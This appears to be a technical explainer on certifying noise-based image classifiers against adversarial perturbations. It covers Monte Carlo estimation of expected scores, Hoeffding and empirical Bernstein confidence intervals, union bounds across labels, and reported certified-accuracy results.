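# Estimating a noisy classifier's expected scores: Monte Carlo averages, Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds, and union bounds across labels

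## What is being estimated when a classifier is run many times under noise?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of K possible labels. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, with the K scores summing to 1, and then predicts the label with the highest score. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same photograph produces the same scores every time.

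Some networks deliberately include a source of random noise. Each run on the same photograph then produces somewhat different scores, and occasionally a different top label, so the network's prediction needs a definition that doesn't depend on the randomness of a single run. One common definition is the label with the highest average score over infinitely many runs. In practice, people average the scores from hundreds or thousands of runs and use inequalities from probability theory to bound the distance between their average and the true one. This is useful for security because, with the right noise, it is possible to prove that no small change to the input alters the prediction, and the proof requires these averages.

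### Scores, draws and expected scores

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, introduced the construction under the name PixelDP. They cut the network in two at some layer. Call the part before the cut g and the part after it h. Between the two they add a vector Z of random numbers with mean zero, from a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution, so that an input x produces the random score vector

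A(x) = h(g(x) + Z).

One run of the network on a fixed x, with a fresh and independent Z, is a draw.

The designer has some choice about where in the network to add the noise. In the simplest version, g does nothing and the noise is added directly to the pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) studied that version with Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and their name for it, randomised smoothing, became the usual one. Lecuyer and colleagues mostly put the noise after the first layer. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they put it inside a small separate network that cleans up the image before passing it to an existing classifier. More recently, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, put it after the layer that turns square patches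 of an image into vectors. The location matters a good deal for the proof of robustness but doesn't change the estimation problem, in which a fixed x goes in and a random score vector comes out.

The expected score of label k is the mean of its score over the noise distribution:

μₖ(x) = E[Aₖ(x)].

Once the input, the weights and the noise distribution are fixed, μₖ(x) is a fixed number with nothing random about it. The classifier of interest returns the label with the largest μₖ(x). The expected scores of the K labels again sum to 1, so any label whose expected score exceeds one half must be the winner, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out. (Many smoothing methods reduce each draw to its top label, a vote, and average those instead of the scores.)

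The expected score μₖ(x) differs from the score the network would give without noise because h is not linear. Suppose a toy classifier takes a single number as input and gives the label "positive" a score of 1 if the number is above zero and 0 otherwise. We add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the input. At x = 0.1 the noise-free score is 1, but the noise pushes the input below zero on 46% of draws, so the expected score is only 0.54. At x = −0.1 the noise-free score is 0 and the expected score is 0.46. Moving between these two inputs therefore changes the noise-free score by 1 but the expected score by only 0.08.

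### Why the expected score needs sampling

The toy example has an exact answer because its expected score is the area under part of a bell curve. For a deep network, the expected score is an integral of h's output over every possible noise vector, and h consists of millions of multiplications interleaved with nonlinear steps. Lecuyer and colleagues found no way to compute that integral analytically. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem with the probabilities they needed, and they call it the one major drawback of the method.

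Evaluating the integral on a grid is also infeasible. The ImageNet pictures that Lecuyer and colleagues used are 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so adding noise to the pixels gives an integral over 268,203 coordinates. A grid with only two values per coordinate would have 2 to the power 268,203 points. Shalizi (2024) explains in *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* that the work of numerical integration typically grows exponentially with the dimension, whereas the error formula for random sampling does not include the dimension.

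*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids sampling. It approximates the distribution of activations at each layer in turn, then computes the expected output from the final approximation. On fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperforms sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by more than a hundredfold. But the networks have random, untrained weights, and the theorems bound the average error over such weights. A certificate needs an error bound for one trained network, so it still requires sampling, at least for now.

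The sampling estimator is as plain as it could be. Fix a label, write a₁, …, aₙ for its scores on n draws, and take the sample mean

m = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n.

Every aᵢ has mean μ, so the sum has mean nμ and m has mean μ. In statistical language m is unbiased: it has no systematic tendency to land too high or too low. For its spread, let v be the variance of the score on a single draw. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has variance nv. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves v/n. The square root of that,

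√(v/n),

is the standard error, the typical size of the gap between m and μ. Halving it takes four times as many draws, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

The lecture notes *Monte Carlo error I* give the same proof, then point out that anyone who could not compute μ can hardly compute v. The solution is to estimate v from the same draws by the sample variance, which is the sum of the squared deviations of the aᵢ from m, divided by n − 1. If even that is unavailable, 1/4 can serve as the worst case, since a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a larger variance.

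That derivation relied on the draws being independent. If they are correlated, m is still unbiased but less precise than it would be with n independent draws. Shalizi shows that n draws with correlations of total strength τ give about the same precision as n/τ independent draws.

### Why anyone wants this number

An attacker can often change a neural network's answer by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. This is possible because nothing limits how steeply the network's scores change from one input to the next. Suitable noise limits how steeply the expected scores can change.

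Lecuyer and colleagues took theirs from differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics from a database without exposing any one person's record. A randomised computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ within a chosen distance of each other and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

They treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. From there the step to expected scores is short. The mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. Apply the privacy inequality at each t, integrate, and the result is

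μₖ(x) ≤ e^ε · μₖ(x′) + δ.

Their experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. With those values, an expected score of 0.90 cannot fall below (0.90 − 0.05)/e, about 0.31, under any perturbation of the size the noise was designed for. This bound is loose, and Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) prove a tighter one for Gaussian noise on the input in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the expected score changes by at most √(2/π), about 0.80, times the distance the input moves. The proof assumes only that the network's scores lie between 0 and 1.

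"Calibrated" here means that the noise is large enough for the perturbation. In PixelDP, its standard deviation is proportional to the perturbation size L and to the sensitivity of g, the largest factor by which g can stretch a change in the input. With a sensitivity of 1, L = 0.1 and the values of ε and δ above, the Gaussian version needs a standard deviation of about 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Lecuyer and colleagues report that noise calibrated for L = 0.1 lowers accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures from 77.5% to 68.3%. Using too little noise is worse, and they attribute the failure of some earlier noise-based defences to noise that was not matched to the sensitivity.

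All of these limits apply to the exact μₖ(x), which the defender never sees. If someone could compute it, the resulting certificate would hold with certainty. Lecuyer and colleagues state that the δ in the privacy guarantee adds no chance of failure, because the inequality above already fully accounts for it. The remaining uncertainty comes from using a sample mean in place of an expected score.

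### The PixelDP prediction procedure

Training uses a single draw per example. The averaging happens only at prediction time, when PixelDP handles an input x as follows.

1. Run the network n times on x, with fresh noise each time.
2. Average the scores label by label. The label with the highest sample mean is the prediction.
3. Compute an interval around each sample mean that accounts for the estimation error, using Hoeffding's inequality or an empirical Bernstein bound. A union bound over the labels makes all K intervals valid together.
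4. Compare the low end of the winner's interval with the high ends of the others, after allowing for how far a perturbation could move the expected scores. If the winner is still ahead, issue a certificate. The largest perturbation for which it stays ahead is the certified radius.

Cohen and colleagues list earlier defences that also averaged over noise, but as a heuristic with no proven guarantee. PixelDP added calibrated noise and accounted for the estimation error, and both practices are still in use. Yan and colleagues certify their vision transformers from 300 draws per image at 95% confidence, although they count votes rather than average scores. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the idea to perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that let software recognise altered copies of a picture. The relevant probabilities generally have no exact formula there either, so the method uses one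 batch of draws to pick the likeliest class and a second, independent batch to bound that class's probability.

### What a confidence interval guarantees

Step 3 depends on confidence intervals, which people often misread. A confidence interval is the output of a procedure that turns n draws into two numbers, a lower end and an upper end. The procedure has failure probability α if, whatever the true μ is, the interval fails to contain μ with probability at most α. The confidence level is 1 − α, which the PixelDP paper writes as η.

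The probability in that definition is over the draws, because the expected score μ is fixed and the interval varies from one batch of draws to the next. If someone repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times on a single photograph, with new noise each time and α = 0.001, they get 10,000 slightly different intervals for μ, and on average at most 10 of them miss it. Any particular interval either contains μ or doesn't, and the draws can't be used to tell which.

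The interval is for the expected score, so it does not predict where the next single score will fall. Single scores usually vary much more than the mean of a thousand of them. The interval also does not show whether the label is correct. A network can give the wrong label an expected score of 0.90, and a large sample will then measure that 0.90 very precisely.

The running example from here on is a classifier with K = 10 labels and n = 1,000 draws on one input, with α = 0.001. The winning label has a sample mean of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.04, which leaves 0.06 for the other eight labels together. The top two labels each have a sample variance of 0.01, so each has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an estimated standard error of 0.1/√1,000, or about 0.0032.

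A gap of 0.86 between the two leaves little doubt about which label has the higher expected score. The width of the intervals still matters because the certified radius is computed from their endpoints, and wider intervals give a smaller radius.

A certificate needs a half-width that is guaranteed to be valid at n = 1,000 for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian approximation can't provide that guarantee. For large n, the sample mean is approximately Gaussian, and a Gaussian quantity stays within 3.29 standard errors of its mean 99.9% of the time, which gives a half-width of about 0.010 here. This half-width doesn't account for the error in the approximation. The runner-up's scores have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.1 but can't go below zero, so they must be skewed, with most draws close to zero and a few far above it. A failure probability of 0.001 also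 concerns the far tail of the distribution, where the Gaussian approximation tends to be least reliable.

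## How does Hoeffding's inequality turn an average into a confidence interval?

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on the error of a sample mean that holds at every sample size and for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Take n independent draws of a label's score, with sample mean m and expected score μ. For any t > 0,

P(m − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The same bound holds for the probability that m falls short of μ by t or more. Adding the two probabilities covers errors in either direction:

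P(|m − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The right-hand side contains only n and t, so anyone can compute it before running the network.

### The proof

The argument below follows the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). It starts from Markov's inequality: if a random quantity Y is never negative and c > 0, then P(Y ≥ c) ≤ E[Y]/c. This holds because outcomes of c or more contribute at least c · P(Y ≥ c) to the mean, and the remaining outcomes can't offset that contribution because none are negative.

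Hoeffding's inequality comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error m − μ. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared error (m − μ)² instead gives Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of an error of at least t by v/(nt²), where v is the variance of a single score. With the largest possible variance, 1/4, and the running example's n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality gives a half-width of 0.5, which is too wide to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller bound on the probability of a large error because an exponential grows much faster than a square.

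Write Xᵢ = aᵢ − μ for the deviation of the i-th score from its mean. The sample mean exceeds μ by at least t exactly when X₁ + … + Xₙ ≥ nt. For any s > 0, multiplying both sides by s and exponentiating leaves the event unchanged, so Markov's inequality gives

P(m − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(s(X₁ + … + Xₙ))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the draws are independent, the mean of that product is the product of the means:

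P(m − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(sX₁)] · … · E[e^(sXₙ)].

Each factor now needs a bound, and Hoeffding's lemma supplies it. If X has mean zero and always lies in an interval of length 1, then

E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(s²/8).

To prove the lemma, let ψ(s) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. Then ψ(0) = 0, and ψ′(0) = 0 because X has mean zero. The second derivative ψ″(s) is the variance X would have if we multiplied the probability of each outcome x by e^(sx) and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. This reweighting creates no new outcomes, so X still lies in the same interval of length 1. Every point of that interval is within 1/2 of its midpoint, so the mean squared distance from the midpoint is at most 1/4. The variance is also at most 1/4, because the mean is the point that minimises the mean squared distance. So ψ″(s) ≤ 1/4 for every s, and integrating twice from zero gives ψ(s) ≤ s²/8.

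Putting the lemma into each of the n factors leaves

P(m − μ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt + ns²/8).

This holds for every positive s, so we can pick the s that makes the bound smallest. The exponent is quadratic in s and reaches its minimum at s = 4t, where it equals −4nt² + 2nt² = −2nt², which gives Hoeffding's inequality. Running the same argument on 1 − aᵢ in place of aᵢ gives the bound for errors in the other direction.

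The factor e^(s²/8) equals E[e^(sX)] for a Gaussian X with mean zero and variance 1/4. The scores need not be Gaussian, but the bound is the same one that these steps would give for Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1/2.

### From the inequality to an interval

To get an interval with failure probability α, set 2e^(−2nt²) equal to α and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − α, the sample mean m lies within t of μ, so the interval from m − t to m + t contains μ.

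In the running example, ln(2/0.001) is 7.60. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0038, and the square root is 0.0616, so the half-width is about 0.062. The winner's interval runs from 0.838 to 0.962. The runner-up's runs from −0.022 to 0.102, and we can cut it off at zero without losing confidence because an expected score is never negative. Each interval on its own has a failure probability of 0.001, but we need a further correction to make the intervals for several labels valid together.

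Reducing the failure probability α increases the half-width only slowly, because α appears only inside a logarithm. The half-width is 0.043 at the more usual 95% level, 0.062 when α is one in a thousand, and 0.085 when α is one in a million. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a study of confidence intervals for performance metrics, derives 1.358/√n for 95% confidence by the same algebra. For a variable that ranges from a to b, the half-width should be (b − a) times the formula above. The study's general formula puts b − a under the square root without squaring it, an error that has no effect when the range is 1.

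A robustness certificate uses only one end of each interval, the lower end for the winner and the upper end for every other label. For a single end, half of the two-sided bound is enough. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to α gives

t = √(ln(1/α) / (2n)),

which is the form in the course notes *Concentration inequalities*. With the running numbers it is 0.059, so the statement "μ is at least 0.841" has a failure probability of at most 0.001. The two-sided interval gave 0.838 for the same end. Someone who states both a lower and an upper limit in this form, each at α, has a total failure probability of up to 2α. Lecuyer and colleagues use the two-sided form for every label in PixelDP, which makes their intervals slightly wider than the certificate needs.

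### What the proof assumes

The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, which requires a bounded range. A network that outputs scores between 0 and 1 meets this requirement by construction. The range must be known in advance. If 1,000 scores all fall between 0.85 and 0.95, the formula still uses a range of 1, because the next score could be 0.2.

The mean of the product equals the product of the means because the draws are independent, and they are independent because each uses fresh noise. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's Inequalities*, proves bounds of this kind under a weaker condition, which lets the draws depend on one another as long as each has the right mean given all the earlier ones. Reusing a noise vector breaks even that condition. If all 1,000 draws shared one noise vector, the sample mean would be a single score, but the formula would still give a half-width of 0.062.

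The number of draws, n, must also be fixed in advance, because the inequality bounds the failure probability at one value of n. If someone recomputes the interval after every draw, planning to stop when it looks good enough, each new interval is another chance to miss μ. If the scores vary at all and the drawing never stops, some interval is certain to miss μ.

The proof requires the draws to be independent and bounded, but they don't have to be Gaussian or identically distributed, and the sample doesn't have to be large. The inequality is valid even at n = 5, although the half-width at α = 0.001 is then 0.87, so the interval is almost uninformative.

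### Comparison with the normal approximation

In the running example, the Gaussian half-width is 0.010, about one sixth of Hoeffding's 0.062. The Gaussian interval, known as the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, so its confidence level is exact only in the limit of large n. At any particular n, the true failure probability can be far above the stated one.

When some scores are rare, a Wald interval can miss the expected score far more often than its stated failure probability. Suppose the noise almost always leaves the winner with a score of 1, but on average one draw in 1,000 gives the whole score to a rival and leaves the winner with 0. The winner's expected score is 0.999. The probability that 1,000 draws include no such event is 0.999^1000, or 37%. In that case every observed score is 1, the sample variance is zero, and the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 1.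 So an interval with a stated failure probability of 0.1% misses the expected score 37% of the time. With the same draws and failure probability, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.938 to 1 and contains 0.999.

Although the interval misses by only 0.001, the error can matter a great deal for a certificate. When PixelDP uses Laplace noise, its check passes if the lower end of the winner's interval exceeds e^(2ε) times the highest upper end among the other labels, where ε grows in proportion to the perturbation size. If all the other labels have Wald intervals containing only the point 0, the check passes for every ε, and the certificate covers perturbations of unlimited size. With the true expected scores, 0.999 and 0.001, the check fails once e^(2ε) reaches 999. With Hoeffding's intervals, it fails once e^(2ε) reaches about 15.

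Taking more draws lowers the failure rate only slowly. With 10,000 draws in the same example, the rare event occurs ten times on average, but about 1% of batches contain three or fewer occurrences. These batches have such a small sample variance that the Wald interval still misses the expected score. The failure rate is therefore about 1%, or ten times the stated 0.1%.

The problem is also erratic. If the true proportion is 0.005, the 95% Wald interval contains it with probability 0.945 when n is 591 and only 0.792 when n is 592. About 15% of batches contain exactly one occurrence of the event, and the extra draw moves the upper end of their intervals from just above 0.005 to just below it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour "chaotic". They find it more widespread than statisticians had appreciated and conclude that the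 common textbook rules for when the interval is safe can't be trusted.

The normal approximation is still useful. When the scores vary smoothly and are not close to either end of the range, it is often accurate, and it gives a better idea of the typical error than Hoeffding's half-width does. *Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) recommends reporting both intervals, so that readers can see how much wider the guaranteed one is.

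### Where the extra width comes from

The running example's Hoeffding interval is 5.9 times as wide as its Wald interval, mostly because Hoeffding's lemma replaces the variance of the scores with its maximum, 1/4. Only a score that is 0 on half of the draws and 1 on the other half has a variance that large. The winner's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the bound uses 0.5, which accounts for a factor of 5.

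The remaining factor of about 1.19 comes from using an exponential bound instead of the Gaussian tail itself, and it would be there even for a fair coin. With 1,000 tosses, the Gaussian half-width at 99.9% confidence is 0.052, and Hoeffding's is again 0.062. The inequality is therefore fairly tight for a fair coin, which is the worst case it has to cover, but loose for scores that vary less. A network that gave the winner a score between 0.899 and 0.901 on every draw would get the same half-width as the coin.

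The interval can be narrowed somewhat without measuring the variance. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) includes a tighter variant of Hoeffding's bound for draws that all have the same distribution, as repeated runs on one input do. For an upper limit on the mean, the variant replaces zero, the lower end of the range, with the smallest observed score. This helps a certificate only slightly, because the runner-up's smallest score can't exceed its sample mean of 0.04, so the range shrinks from 1 to 0.96 at best. By symmetry, a lower limit for the winner can use the largest observed score in place of 1, but that score is at least 0.90, so the range shrinks to 0.90 at best.

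Hoeffding's own paper contains a sharper inequality that takes account of where the mean lies. As Bentkus restates it, the probability that the sample mean reaches some value a above μ is at most

[ (μ/a)^a · ((1 − μ)/(1 − a))^(1 − a) ]^n.

The interval contains every μ for which the bound, evaluated at the observed sample mean, is at least α/2. For the winner in the running example, it runs from 0.859 to 0.933, compared with 0.838 to 0.962 from the simple formula. It is narrower because a score between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), which is 0.09 at μ = 0.9. Near μ = 0.5 that limit is close to 1/4, and the sharper inequality gives almost the same interval as the simple formula.

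Bentkus shows that this is the best possible inequality of its product form. He credits the first improvement to Michel Talagrand in 1995, but Talagrand's bound contains a constant with no stated value, so it can't be used to compute an interval. Bentkus's own theorem has explicit constants and shows that coin tosses are close to the worst case for any given mean. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their sum reaches a given whole number is at most e (about 2.72) times the probability that n tosses of a biased coin give at least that many heads, where the chance of heads is the average of the scores' means.

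The winner's scores have a sample variance of 0.01, a ninth of the worst-case variance of 0.09 that a mean of 0.9 permits. An empirical Bernstein bound can use this difference because it includes the sample variance, unlike any bound based only on the range and the mean.

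## When does an empirical Bernstein bound give a narrower interval?

With ten labels, 1,000 draws and α = 0.001, an empirical Bernstein bound gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's inequality when the sample variance of a label's scores is below about 0.10. With 10,000 draws the threshold rises to about 0.18, and with 100 draws Hoeffding's interval is narrower whatever the variance. The threshold depends on the number of draws because the empirical Bernstein bound uses a variance estimated from the same draws as the mean.

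### If the variance were known

Suppose we know v, the variance of a single score. Hoeffding's proof then needs only one change, in the step that bounds E[e^(sX)] for a deviation X with mean zero. Hoeffding's lemma gives e^(s²/8) from the range alone. Bennett's inequality also uses v. The function (e^u − 1 − u)/u² increases with u, so for any X that never exceeds 1 and any s > 0,

e^(sX) ≤ 1 + sX + X²(e^s − 1 − s).

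Taking the mean of both sides removes the sX term and turns X² into v. Since 1 + y ≤ e^y for every y, the result is

E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(v(e^s − 1 − s)).

For small s the exponent is close to vs²/2, which equals Hoeffding's s²/8 when v = 1/4 and is smaller for any lower variance. The best s no longer gives a tidy formula, but Bernstein's simplification replaces e^s − 1 − s with the slightly larger s²/(2(1 − s/3)) and makes the algebra manageable. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the outcome in this form: with probability at least 1 − α,

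μ − m ≤ √(2v ln(1/α)/n) + ln(1/α)/(3n).

The square-root term is the one-sided Hoeffding half-width multiplied by 2√v, which is the ratio of the true standard deviation to the largest possible one. The other term covers rare, large deviations, which a small variance doesn't rule out. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it matters less as the number of draws grows.

In the running example, requiring all ten two-sided intervals to hold simultaneously changes ln(1/α) to ln(2K/α), which is 9.90. If the variance v were known to be 0.01, the half-width would then be 0.017, compared with 0.070 from Hoeffding's inequality with the same correction. In practice, v is unknown.

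### What it costs to estimate the variance

Putting the sample variance V in place of v would make the bound invalid, because V is sometimes too small. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove a limit on how far the true standard deviation can exceed the sample one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√v ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

Their proof starts by asking how much a single score can affect V. Replacing one score lowers nV by at most 1, and the squares of the n possible reductions add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nV itself. A small sample variance therefore can't move much. For quantities with this property, an existing inequality gives

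P(v − V > s) ≤ e^(−(n − 1)s²/(2v)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and completing the square in √v yields the limit on the standard deviation.

The remaining step spends half of α on the known-variance bound and half on the limit for √v. Substituting the limit into the square-root term produces an extra 2 ln(2/α)/(n − 1), after a little rounding up. Adding the ln(2/α)/(3n) that was already there gives the one-sided half-width

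√(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

So the constant 7/3 is 2 + 1/3, and six sevenths of the last term is there because the variance is unknown. Maurer and Pontil note that Audibert and colleagues had already published a similar bound with a slightly worse constant.

At 1,000 draws, having to estimate the standard deviation widens the interval considerably. In the running example, the sample standard deviation is 0.1, but with α shared among ten labels and the two ends of each interval, the upper limit on the true standard deviation is 0.246. The draws therefore rule out a standard deviation of 0.5, but they don't show that it is as low as 0.1.

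The last term also keeps the interval from shrinking to a single point when V is zero, which is how the Wald interval fails. In the earlier example, V is zero when a batch of 1,000 draws misses the rare event, but the two-sided empirical Bernstein interval still runs from 0.981 to 1 and contains the true value, 0.999.

### The two-sided version in the running example

A two-sided interval needs the one-sided bound twice, at α/2 each, so the logarithm becomes ln(4/α). It is easy to miss this because the one-sided formula already has a 2 in its logarithm, exactly where the two-sided Hoeffding formula has one. In Hoeffding's formula the 2 pays for the second end. In the empirical Bernstein formula it pays for estimating the variance. (A more careful count gives ln(3/α), since both ends can share a single limit on the standard deviation, but this narrows the running example's interval by only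 about 2%.)

For ten labels, the logarithm is ln(4K/α) = ln(40,000), or 10.60. With V = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the square-root term is 0.0146 and the other term is 0.0248. Their sum gives a half-width of 0.039, compared with 0.070 from Hoeffding's inequality. The winner's interval narrows from 0.830–0.970 to 0.861–0.939.

If the scores had the largest possible variance, 0.25, the empirical Bernstein half-width would be 0.098, about 40% wider than Hoeffding's. Its square-root term alone would be 0.073, slightly more than Hoeffding's half-width, because the logarithm in that term is larger.

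### The variance at which the two bounds are equal

Write H for ln(2K/α) and B for ln(4K/α). Setting the two half-widths equal and solving for V gives

V* = (n/(2B)) · (√(H/(2n)) − 7B/(3(n − 1)))².

An empirical Bernstein bound gives a narrower interval when V is below V*, as long as the expression inside the large brackets is positive. For ten labels and α = 0.001, the numbers are as follows.

| Draws | Hoeffding half-width | Empirical Bernstein half-width at V = 0.01 | V* |
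|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.128 | 0.109 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.0071 | 0.185 |
| 100,000 | 0.0070 | 0.0017 | 0.218 |

With 125 draws or fewer, the bracket is negative because the 7B/(3(n − 1)) term alone exceeds Hoeffding's half-width. An empirical Bernstein bound then gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's inequality, even if all the scores are identical. As n grows, V* approaches H/(4B), or about 0.234. If the variance of the scores is above that, Hoeffding's inequality gives the narrower interval at every n.

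The sample mean m can be enough to show that the empirical Bernstein interval is narrower, because V is at most m(1 − m)n/(n − 1). At 1,000 draws, V must be below the threshold of 0.098 for any label with a mean above 0.89 or below 0.11. At 300 draws, the mean has to be above 0.97 or below 0.03. A classifier that is confident under noise meets the 1,000-draw condition for nearly every label, but one that splits its score between two labels may not.

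Hoeffding's sharper inequality is a stronger comparison than his simple formula because it also gives narrower intervals when the mean is close to 0 or 1. At 1,000 draws, with the same correction for ten labels, it gives the winner a lower end of 0.853 and the runner-up an upper end of 0.074. The empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.861 and 0.079, which is tighter for the winner but looser for the runner-up. The guaranteed gap between the two labels is 0.78 either way, so measuring the variance adds almost nothing to using the mean alone. At 10,000 draws it does help, putting the lower end 0.007 below the winner's sample mean, compared with 0.014 for the sharper Hoeffding inequality.

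### Picking the narrower interval after the draws

Someone who doesn't know the variance may want to compute both intervals and keep the narrower one. If each has a failure probability of α, the failure probability of the one they keep is only guaranteed to be at most 2α, because it can be wrong whenever either interval is wrong. The actual failure rate is probably still below α, since both bounds are conservative, but a certificate has to use the proven bound of 2α.

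Splitting α equally between the two bounds restores the guarantee and widens the intervals only slightly. In the running example, the empirical Bernstein half-width grows from 0.039 to 0.041 and Hoeffding's from 0.070 to 0.073. With probability at least 1 − α, both intervals then contain the expected score, so we can keep the higher of the two lower ends and the lower of the two upper ends.

The split isn't needed if the choice doesn't depend on the draws that go into the interval. For example, the choice can be Hoeffding's inequality because n is 100, or it can be based on a separate pilot batch, which requires extra runs.

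### Making the variance smaller

The variance depends on the network as well as the noise, so a designer can try to reduce it. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, start from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. Let h(Z) be a smooth function of independent Gaussian noise coordinates, each with variance σ². Then

Var[h(Z)] ≤ σ² · E[‖∇h(Z)‖²],

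where ∇h is the gradient, the vector of slopes in each direction. If h never changes by more than C times the distance its input moves, C is a Lipschitz constant of h. The gradient's length is then at most C, and the variance is at most σ²C². With σ = 0.25 and C = 0.4, for example, the standard deviation of a score is at most 0.1, as in the running example.

If the Lipschitz constant C were proven, there would be no need to estimate the variance. Delattre and colleagues mention a related inequality for Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise, which would give a half-width of about 0.014 in the running example if σC were 0.1. They reject it for ordinary networks because computing the exact constant is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general) and because the constant can greatly overstate the variance.

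The Poincaré inequality can overstate how much a score varies, as in one experiment by Delattre and colleagues. They use a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 5, scores that sum to 3 instead of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.34. The inequality then limits a score's standard deviation to 1.7, but any quantity between 0 and 3 has a standard deviation of at most 1.5. The inequality explains why smoother networks tend to have steadier scores, but Delattre and colleagues compute the interval from the measured variance, using the Maurer–Pontil bound.

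Their other lever is the map from logits to scores. Logits are the raw numbers that a network computes for the labels, with no fixed range or sum. Most networks use softmax, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total. Hardmax gives 1 to the largest logit and 0 to the rest, which turns the draw into a vote. Sparsemax picks the point closest to the logits among all score vectors that are non-negative and sum to 1, and often gives unlikely labels exactly zero. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, the three maps give these scores:

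| Map | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hardmax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A wider gap helps the certificate, but the maps that widen it can also increase the variance. Delattre and colleagues give the example of a quantity that varies slightly and symmetrically around 1/2. Rounding it to 0 or 1 raises its variance to the maximum of 1/4, however small the variance was before. Dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature gives intermediate choices, since softmax and sparsemax both approach hardmax as the temperature falls.

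LVM-RS chooses a map separately for each image. It tries the three maps at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50 on a preliminary batch of draws, computes the certified radius that each combination would give, and keeps the best. It then computes the final interval from a new batch. The new batch is essential because choosing the best combination and certifying on the same draws would cause the problem described in the previous subsection, here with 150 candidates.

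### How much certified accuracy it gains

Certified accuracy at size ε is the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate covering every perturbation up to ε. Delattre and colleagues compare LVM-RS with a 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues, which removes the noise from each picture with a separate network, classifies it with a vision transformer and counts votes. Both use α = 0.001 and the same pretrained networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100,000 draws per image, the best result over three noise levels was:

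| ε | Carlini and colleagues | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.72% | 88.49% |
| 0.25 | 74.41% | 76.21% |
| 0.5 | 58.25% | 60.22% |
| 0.75 | 40.96% | 43.76% |
| 1.0 | 29.91% | 32.35% |

On ImageNet, with 10,000 draws, the gains were smaller and less regular. Certified accuracy rose from 69.57% to 69.84% at ε = 0.5 and from 51.55% to 53.85% at ε = 1, stayed at 36.04% at ε = 1.5, and rose from 14.01% to 14.31% at ε = 3. Computation took slightly longer on ImageNet, at 7.03 seconds per image instead of 6.46, and almost the same time on CIFAR-10.

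The gains look larger at a fixed, high noise level. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, certified accuracy at ε = 0.5 rose from 33.08% to 43.19%. But a defender who cares about perturbations of that size would choose less noise, so the table above is the fairer comparison.

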